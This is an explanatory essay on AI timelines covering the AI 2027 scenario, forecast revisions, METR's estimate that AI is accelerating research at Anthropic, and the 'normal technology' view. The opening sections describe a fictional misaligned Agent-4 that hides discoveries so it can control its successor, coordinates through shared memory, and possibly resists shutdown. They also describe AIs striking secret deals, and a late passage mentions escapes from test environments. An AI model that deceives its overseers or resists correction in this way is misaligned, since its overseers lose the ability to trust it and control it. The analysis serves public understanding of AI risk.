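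In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to reassess. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, then brings in several dozen outside researchers and questions isolated copies, which contradict one another. This shows that Agent-4 has been hiding discoveries it could use to control its successor, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. The replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in readable English. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by then. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but researchers can see how, and by January 2028 they have built an aligned successor.

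To make up the lost time, the president merges the five trailing American companies into OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 per cent. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending. American and Chinese AIs again make a deal behind a public treaty, but this time the American one serves its owners. China's government falls in a bloodless coup, and a world government forms under obvious American control. Most people live well, but a very small group controls the AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues present this as their best guess at how people might stay in charge from that point, and say they do not recommend it. Axios reported that their later policy plan instead proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040.

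### Could one vote decide so much?

The result would flip if just two members changed sides. This illustrates well how close the decision might be, but the vote can settle the outcome only if many other things go right.

After the vote to slow down, researchers still have to solve, in about three months, a problem they had failed to solve for years. The executives and officials who control the AI have to resist using it to seize power, which some of them privately consider. China has to hold back from attacking Taiwan. When superintelligence arrives, the staff have to trust safety tests that the AIs mostly wrote, because there is no time for anything better. If any of these steps fails, the vote to slow down may still lead to something close to the race ending, or to a dictatorship.

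By October, Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and much of its daily work, so it would probably notice the company preparing to lock the shared memory. One author replied to this objection that the AI might be brilliant at research but poor at office politics, and that the committee might act before it could react. He accepted that the objection might make the slowdown ending less likely. A follow-up scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), explores an Agent-4 that resists.

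The same follow-up gives OpenBrain two American rivals, each only a month behind, because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026. This weakens the committee more than Agent-4's resistance does. A committee that controls one dominant company can slow down American AI, at least for a while. If three companies are level, slowing one only makes it fall behind, unless the government restrains the other two.

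Some earlier choices look at least as important as the committee's October vote, which is the most visible decision point but comes after most of the good options have gone. In March 2027 OpenBrain lets its models reason in long strings of numbers instead of English, which makes them more capable but their reasoning unreadable. AI 2027 says that misalignment would be much easier to notice if the models still reasoned mostly in honest English, and that the whole story would then be more optimistic. The committee would probably also have had far better evidence. Tighter security before February might have left OpenBrain with a longer lead. After the vote, accepting China's offer in November might still have prevented disaster in the race ending.

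### How the predictions compare with events

In February 2026 the authors checked their forecasts for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace and most qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July they raised the figure to about 75 per cent on preliminary evidence, and in August they gave a range of 70 to 90 per cent.

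The average combines very different results. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI 2027 predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, but the best model scored 74.5 per cent. The average also depends on the weighting, and the February figure rises from 65 to 75 per cent if every prediction counts equally instead of every category.

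The forecast for uplift, the amount by which AI makes its users more productive, was the least accurate. Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the AI Futures Project's own estimate, uplift had reached only 17 per cent of the predicted amount. The AI Futures Project (2026) replied that the grade was arguably too harsh because the original starting point was wrong. When the team wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its trial in which AI slowed experienced developers down. The team now thinks uplift in late 2025 was about the level it had originally estimated for early 2025.

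That is a reasonable explanation of the low grade, but it also means AI 2027 started with too high an estimate of the quantity that drives its whole path. Revenue and data centres can grow on schedule without AI speeding up research at all. The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extend existing trends, and AI 2027 says its uncertainty increases substantially after that. A good grade for 2025 is therefore some evidence about the first step but very little about the third.

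At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so they estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030 instead.

### The dispute over the curve

The scenario's date for a superhuman coder came from a separate model, which projects METR's time horizon forward until it is long enough for such a coder. The time horizon is the length of coding task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that an AI can complete with a given reliability, here 80 per cent.

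In mid-2025 a computational physicist who had gone through the code published a long critique. His main target was the faster-than-exponential curve to which the forecasters gave about 40 per cent of the weight. It starts with a horizon of 15 minutes that doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

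4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, and the formula gives no sensible answer beyond that. Neither the starting horizon nor the horizon a superhuman coder is supposed to need affects this limit. When another reader changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the chosen curve and very little on what AI can do today.

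The critic also objected that the model treated the 10 per cent and the 15 minutes as exactly known, and that the arguments for the curve were weak. One argument was that companies now release models sooner after training them. But if so, successive generations were trained further apart than their release dates suggest, which points to slower growth.

Lifland and his colleagues dropped that argument. They agreed that a graph they had shared did not represent a typical run of their model, and apologised for it. According to AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland had already revised the model in May after earlier feedback, which moved his dates somewhat later. A further version treated the 10 per cent as uncertain. But they kept the general shape. Their best argument for it, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), is that if AI will one day beat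 people at tasks of every length, the horizon has to become infinite at some point, which an ordinary exponential never does.

I think both sides have a point, because the argument supports such a curve eventually but doesn't establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is. In the December model, using an ordinary exponential with Kokotajlo's other settings moved the forecast for automated coding from 2029 to 2034.

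### Forecasts since publication

The December 2025 AI Futures Model replaced the superhuman coder milestone with the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can do the work of a leading company's whole coding staff. It also accounted for software research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out, which the old model had ignored, and fixed a bug that had exaggerated how much AI would help before coding was fully automated. With Lifland's central settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from a smaller effect of early automation. Slower growth in compute and staff added about one year, and counting the compute that experiments need added about another. Revised estimates, mostly of the time-horizon trend, added the remaining year.

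So most of the delay came from better modelling, and less from new evidence about AI. Lifland had partly anticipated this. At publication, his own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, about two years later than his model's, because he expected the model to contain mistakes. When newspapers reported the new dates, the AI Futures Project objected to what it called substantial errors in the coverage in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

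The new model also weakened the case for an explosive final stage. In the old model, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 30 per cent less time than the one before. In the new model, if AI improved only at choosing and interpreting experiments, each doubling would take 20 per cent longer in the median case. Under that assumption, doublings got faster in only 38 per cent of simulations. More compute and better coding could still make the takeoff fast. Kokotajlo still expected basically the same sequence of events as in the scenario, perhaps a year or two later.

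| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AC | Lifland's median for AC | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2030 | Mid-2032 | Corrected model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Coding uplift and revenue added |

New measurements played a larger part in the April revision. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites a new version of METR's measure and results for three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough to change his judgment of what the measurements mean, and he lowered the horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one.

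It is hard to know what horizon an AC needs, which was one reason to look for other methods. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate revenue and coding uplift, and prefer the uplift method. In its simplest version, uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an AC at 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

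The evidence for the starting value was poor. A METR study found uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated about 4 in an internal survey, but people who use these tools have overestimated their benefits before. The forecast date is not very sensitive to the starting value, however. Starting from 1.2 gives an AC in about May 2029, and starting from 4 gives one in the autumn of 2027.

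Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three methods, which made the team somewhat more confident, but the ranges remained wide. Lifland's 80 per cent range for an AC ran from June 2027 to October 2070, even assuming that companies would go as fast as the technology allowed. On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 after all.

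## How much AI is speeding up AI research

That announcement rested mainly on a measurement from the autumn of 2026, when an outside team examined one company's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Until 2026, anyone who argued for a fast path had to guess how much AI would help with AI research.

If the pace of AI progress doubles once, two years of progress take one year. Progress becomes explosive only if each gain speeds up the next, and measuring the current speedup gives partial evidence of whether that happens.

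### The feedback loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) considers a company where AI does all the research and the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Progress then has to come from software, which includes training methods, model designs, data and the tools around a model. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further, but improvements get harder to find as the easy discoveries are used up.

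If one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its software's efficiency, the same chips can run two researchers after two months. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows in this example because each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last but only doubles the number of researchers.

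Now suppose that the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half. These take 1.5 months and about 1.1 months. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many of them would fit into

2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months

Physical limits would stop this at some point, but nobody knows how far above human-level AI they are.

The two cases differ in a single number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For software to double, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Meanwhile the workforce has doubled, so each doubling takes

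2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. The table starts with a doubling time of one month.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for five doublings (32-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 300 days |
| 1 | 1 | 152 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 122 days |
| 3 | 0.63 | 74 days |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below. But the first year could be very fast even if *r* is below 1. With *r* at 0.7, software becomes 32 times better in about ten months.

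The formula also assumes that twice as many researchers do twice as much useful work, but in practice they duplicate one another's efforts. If twice as many researchers did only 1.62 times as much useful work, and *r* were 1.2, each doubling would take about 10 per cent longer than the last, so the explosion would not last.

To estimate *r*, the research group Epoch AI compared improvements in algorithms with the number of people working on them. Its central estimate for image recognition was 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4). Its estimates for other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Forethought raised the likely range for AI software to 1–4, because these figures mostly leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. It then lowered the range to 0.5–2, because researchers' computing power was also growing quickly at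 the time, and some of their discoveries may have depended on that growth.

So we can't tell from the historical record which side of 1 we are on. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by nine economists, breaks the loop into separate effects. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), say the most uncertain link is how much an increase in AI's capabilities speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. The new measurement bears most directly on this link.

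### What METR found at Anthropic

METR, which developed the time-horizon measure, published the measurement on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

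The main evidence that METR could publish is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast scores rose before and after October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
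| METR's overall judgment | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The overall judgment compares the current rate with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and applies only to well-specified tasks. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the comparison with other companies misleading instead.

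Outsiders who track only released models would have missed much of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic announced Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Including the internal models rules out that pattern, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

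METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. An obvious candidate is a new way of training models. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A good new technique like this can speed up progress for a while without creating a feedback loop.

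The 80 per cent is therefore the assessment's most important number for understanding the loop, but also the hardest to check. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version.

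METR also disclosed problems with the process. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

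None of this is a strong reason to think the estimate is too high. METR had not expected much acceleration, and Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who change their minds after seeing confidential data deserve some trust. Still, the published evidence alone supports anything from a slight acceleration to a nearly threefold one.

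### From faster coders to faster progress

In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, and that engineers were each contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Research has probably sped up by much less, since a similar speedup would mean the company was making decades of progress in a year.

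Part of the explanation is that code now takes much less effort to produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company's engineers once wrote all their code themselves, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and later let agents edit entire files. Readers of a post by Thomas Kwa of METR discussed what the growth in code can show. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each project needs a fixed amount of code. If coding became instantaneous, they could do at most twice as many projects and write at most twice as much code. So a 45-fold increase in code means that each project now uses far more of it than before. Researchers may be testing many more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

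Faster coding passes through three stages before it becomes faster AI progress, and loses force at each. Here is a rough calculation with invented but reasonable shares:

- Coding takes up half of researchers' time. If it becomes ten times faster, researchers get through about 1.8 times as much work.
- Research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, software progress speeds up by the square root of 1.8, or about 1.35.
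- Software supplies half of AI progress, and growth in training compute supplies the rest at an unchanged rate. Overall progress is then about 1.17 times as fast.

A tenfold uplift for coders thus produces an acceleration of 17 per cent.

Cotra applies similar reasoning in the opposite direction. If AI progress is twice as fast overall but training compute is still growing at its old rate, software progress must be more than twice as fast. It must be three times as fast if software supplied half of the earlier progress (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2), and 2.5 times as fast if software supplied two-thirds. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, which she squares to get a labour uplift of 4 to 9. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Her final guess is about 10.

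A tenfold speedup here means that researchers do everything ten times faster, as if each had ten days for every calendar day. Hiring ten times as many researchers would achieve much less, because they would have to coordinate and would often repeat one another's work.

Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which fits well but isn't confirmation. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. A missing answer was also counted as a negative one.

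In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Leading that share of the work cannot by itself produce a tenfold uplift, because even if that work took no human time, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of only 1.35 times. Most of a tenfold uplift would have to come from work that people still lead, with AI doing much of it. This fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life".

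### Whether compute for experiments runs short

Researchers usually have to train a model to find out if a new training idea works. These experiments take compute, and a company that suddenly had a million excellent AI researchers would still have the same number of chips. How much the extra researchers would speed up its research depends on how well thinking can replace experimenting, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The table shows how much research a company gets from more labour with its compute held fixed, when labour and compute start out equally important.

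| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No ceiling |

Below 1, no amount of labour can get past the ceiling. Above 1, extra labour eventually makes up for almost any shortage of compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model gave an estimate above 1, which would mean that labour could replace compute. Their second model, which accounted for frontier experiments getting more expensive as the largest models grow, gave an estimate below 1. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether a useful experiment has to be close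 in size to the best current model. Statistical analysis alone seems unlikely to settle which is right with only four companies and about a decade of data.

METR's result is more informative. Davidson argues in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that it rules out the strongest bottleneck views, which some economists have held. If those views were right, extra labour would have made little difference while compute grew at its old rate, but progress roughly doubled. The first row of the table does not fit this result, because its ceiling of 2 is below the 2.5 to 3 that Cotra thinks software progress needs.

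But compute may still become a bottleneck after only a little more acceleration. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 but compute has a weight of 30 per cent instead of 50, ten times the labour gives 2.7 times the research, which is consistent with what METR found. Unlimited labour would give only 3.3 times. If software supplies half of progress, overall acceleration would be about 1.85 now and could never exceed about 2.2 without faster growth in compute. In a single year's data, a loop that is about to become explosive can look the same as one that is about to level off.

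Davidson thinks this later kind of bottleneck is the most plausible. He adds that some algorithms may only be useful at larger scales, so a company whose compute stopped growing would never discover them. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is evidence against a limit just above today's pace, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

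Labs can also reduce the compute that experiments need. Every gain in training efficiency lets the same chips run more experiments. Small models can sometimes replace large ones in experiments, as when OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI systems doing research, if they had time to spare, could also stop failing runs early and study every result closely. The amount of compute saved depends on how good the AI is at choosing experiments.

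### Research judgement, data and training time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured AI models' research judgement separately from their programming skill. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, models designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. Twenty-four human experts were also recruited, and each model was compared with the best human attempt on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, and models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend is accurate, the best models at the start of that period were perhaps a quarter to a third as efficient as the best human attempts.

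For a company short of compute, better research choices have much the same effect as extra chips. The result therefore weakens two objections to the view that progress will be fast: that AI lacks research judgement, and that the need to run experiments will slow it down. But eight tasks are a small sample, and a company's largest experiments may need a different kind of judgement from tasks that fit into a study.

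A month later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluation of public models and added longer tasks that are harder to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

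These results are compatible because the tasks require different skills. *TasteVal* gives a model a research task and tests how it decides to make progress. Designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring, and experienced people have to judge that decision. Models may therefore already be better than experts at choosing the next experiment but still poor at choosing which questions to study. If so, people could keep setting the direction of research for some time after AI had taken over most of the work, and the speed of their decisions would limit overall progress.

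Part of the problem is a shortage of training data on choosing research directions. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, has worked best in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. By contrast, it may take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, and there is often no way to tell what would have happened with a different one. This limits how many examples a company can collect, however many AI researchers it runs. Fast automated experiments would shorten the wait for some of the answers, though.

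Training time may also be a bottleneck. The largest models take months to train, so even perfect researchers might have to wait for each new generation. Forethought expects this to delay an intelligence explosion more than prevent it. For example, if algorithms became 30 times more efficient, a company could finish training in a third of the time and still put ten times as much effective compute into the model. It could also improve existing models without retraining them from scratch.

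Experts disagreed about the automation of AI research before the evidence from 2026. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on a July 2025 workshop on the subject, describes a split among outside observers. Some saw the beginning of full automation, and others saw a routine extension of existing software tools. The 2026 evidence is hard to reconcile with the second view, at least at Anthropic. It is less informative about how far automation will go, which the economists writing for METR also leave open. They explain that an acceleration could fade because of shortages of data or of compute for training, running models and experiments, or because AI might improve only in skills specific to research. They do not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

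### The November forecasts

The forecasters behind AI 2027 revised their dates five days after METR published its assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's assessment that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would be. Attributing 80 per cent of METR's measured increase from 1 to 1.9 to AI gives roughly the same figure.

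This was unlikely under their own model. Less than three months earlier, even the version with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, had put the chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November below 4 per cent. Kokotajlo had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029 at 50 per cent. A company with a SAR would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Now all the authors thought that a SAR would probably arrive during 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, would arrive before 2028.

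They used several methods to reach a date for a SAR:

| Method | Central date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
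| The full model, assuming an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because most of these methods rely on data from one company, much of it reported by the company or its staff, and several use METR's estimate. If that estimate is too high, most of the dates will be too early. The full model's date also moves later when the authors add an assumption that AI-driven acceleration was 1.2 in May. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 by November is slower than the model typically produces from the November figure alone.

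When an outcome that was given less than a 4 per cent chance apparently happens, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. If AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, the AI-driven acceleration would be only 1.24, close to what Greenblatt had predicted for the year. The revision is reasonable given METR's central estimate, but someone who puts more weight on the lower end of its range should revise much less.

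Davidson has become much more confident that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. He updated mainly because a moderate improvement in models produced a surprisingly large increase in useful research labour. He learned less about whether compute will limit what that labour can do, and only a little about how much progress each unit of research brings. He thinks it is still uncertain whether progress would keep accelerating after full automation. Even if it didn't, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and he thinks the world could not cope with that.

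People can still change the outcome by deliberately slowing down. A company can decide how much research to hand to AI and how fast to use the results. Forethought suggested in 2025 that companies should agree not to exceed some rate of software progress, such as five times the recent pace, without strong security and outside oversight. Anthropic already has its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration, and said on 10 November that it had met it. Lifland and colleagues go further and call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Any such limit requires reliable measurements of the pace, and for now the company that would have to slow down also decides which measurements the public can see.

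They estimate that AI-driven acceleration is now five months ahead of AI 2027, although in February, when they graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, they found that events were moving more slowly than it had predicted. These findings can both be true, because AI can be progressing faster than the scenario predicted while its benchmark scores are still behind. They also cover different periods, since most of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI came later and is clearest in models that Anthropic had not released.

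The five-month lead is less certain than the acceleration. AI 2027's multipliers cover only the algorithmic half of progress, so an overall acceleration of 1.7 corresponds to a multiplier of about 2.4. That is between the scenario's multipliers of 1.5 for early 2026 and 3 for January 2027. This rough conversion therefore puts the real world close to the scenario's schedule, with no clear lead.

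## AI as Normal Technology and the pace of adoption

However fast AI research goes, a hospital still has to decide whether a model may read its scans, teach its doctors to work with the results and settle who is liable for mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this kind of work sets the pace at which AI changes the world, and that it will take decades. Narayanan is a computer science professor at Princeton, where Kapoor was a doctoral candidate when they wrote the essay. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, two weeks after AI 2027 came out, and readers have treated the two as opposites since.

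Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" to put it in the same class as electricity and the internet, so they expect profound changes. They don't expect AI's capabilities to level off. When disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 brought them new readers, they replied in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a weak model was no reason to agree with them, and that a breakthrough would be no reason to disagree. Refuting their view therefore requires evidence about products, jobs and institutions rather than test scores. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

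### Four stages and what slows them

*AI as Normal Technology* describes a path in which better methods let companies build products. If the products are useful, individuals start to use them. If enough people do, firms, professions and legislatures reorganise around them. The largest effects come only after that reorganisation. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides for a World Bank conference give a separate measure and separate speed limits for each stage.

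| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Capability outruns reliability |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys of use | Learning curves and safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

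The argument in "AI as Normal Technology" depends least on the first row. AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, but Kapoor and Narayanan say their conclusion would hold even if methods could improve arbitrarily fast.

The gap between capability and reliability is more important. An agent that gets each step of a job right 99 per cent of the time and never notices its own mistakes will finish a 70-step job without an error only about half the time. To finish 95 per cent of such jobs without an error, it would have to get each step right 99.93 per cent of the time. A business may need that higher rate, even though 99 per cent can be enough for a successful demonstration.

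Practice in the real world could close the gap, but it is slow where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed them to drive in harder conditions and collect better data. This took over two decades because safety limited how much driving each round could add. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so an AI product may have to learn it separately in each firm, and firms may not want to share the data. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, and societies will limit how many of these AI developers can run.

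Safety concerns also slow adoption directly. Kapoor and Narayanan listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting what they will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. A sepsis warning tool built by the medical software company Epic shows one reason for caution. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results included cases that doctors had already caught.

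Even where little can go wrong, people take time to change their habits. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies a gain of about 25 per cent per hour of AI use. These figures are old, and if AI assisted half of all working hours with the same gain per hour, productivity would rise by about 12.5 per cent.

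"AI as Normal Technology" uses factory electrification as its main example of slow adaptation. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics. A steam-powered factory had one large engine turning a long shaft, and its machines stood wherever belts could connect them to it. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else gained little. The large gains came when owners laid out whole factories around the flow of production. They also had to give workers more autonomy and change how they hired and trained them, all of which they learned to do by trial and error.

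An insurer that gives each clerk a chatbot makes the same mistake as the owner who only replaced the engine. But the comparison overstates the likely delay in one respect, because an insurer can redesign its claims process without putting up a new building. A new insurer could also start without clerks and have nothing to reorganise, though it would still need a licence.

### Capability, power and the choice to deploy

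Kapoor and Narayanan think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate about control. They separate capability (what a system can do) from power (the ability to change one's environment). Modern people have almost the same biology as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan's 2026 interview on The Ezra Klein Show, *Intelligence Isn't Power*, takes its title from this distinction.

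A model's ability to trade shares very well is a capability, which becomes power when a bank gives the model an account. The bank can also cap the model's trades, log them, restrict its access to other systems and install a switch that stops trading after unusual losses. Stock markets introduced new switches of this kind after the 2010 Flash Crash, in which automated trading probably played a part.

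To prevent a loss of control, people can stop capable systems from becoming powerful, or they can try to make sure that powerful systems have the right goals. Researchers who expect superintelligence mostly doubt that the first approach will work and concentrate on the second, which is alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan take the opposite view. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, so they think the outcome depends mainly on what people allow AI systems to do, which makes deployment the pivotal decision.

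*AI as Normal Technology* argues against having a person approve every action, because the person would end up approving actions without checking them or the company would lose to a less careful rival. It favors audits, monitoring, reversible actions and simpler systems that supervise more capable ones. It predicts that much of human work will become this kind of control, along with specifying what the AI should do. Companies have commercial reasons to keep control, since unreliable systems are bad for business, and regulation can make careless companies pay for the harm they cause.

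In AI as Normal Technology, the decision points are spread over thousands of banks, hospitals and agencies, whereas in AI 2027 one committee vote decides the outcome. This makes one bad choice less likely to be fatal, but it also means nobody can decide for everyone. AI as Normal Technology also assumes that AI systems mostly have the power people give them, which the escapes from test environments call into question.

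### What the evidence of 2026 supports

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent, as Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21 per cent.

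This is harder to reconcile with the normal-technology view than a high exam score. Kapoor and Narayanan had objected that passing the bar exam reveals little about practising law, but these projects are work that somebody wanted done. The index leaves out most of the work around a project, such as figuring out what the client needs, writing the brief and taking responsibility for the result. A finished project also reveals little about jobs that consist of dealing with colleagues over many months.

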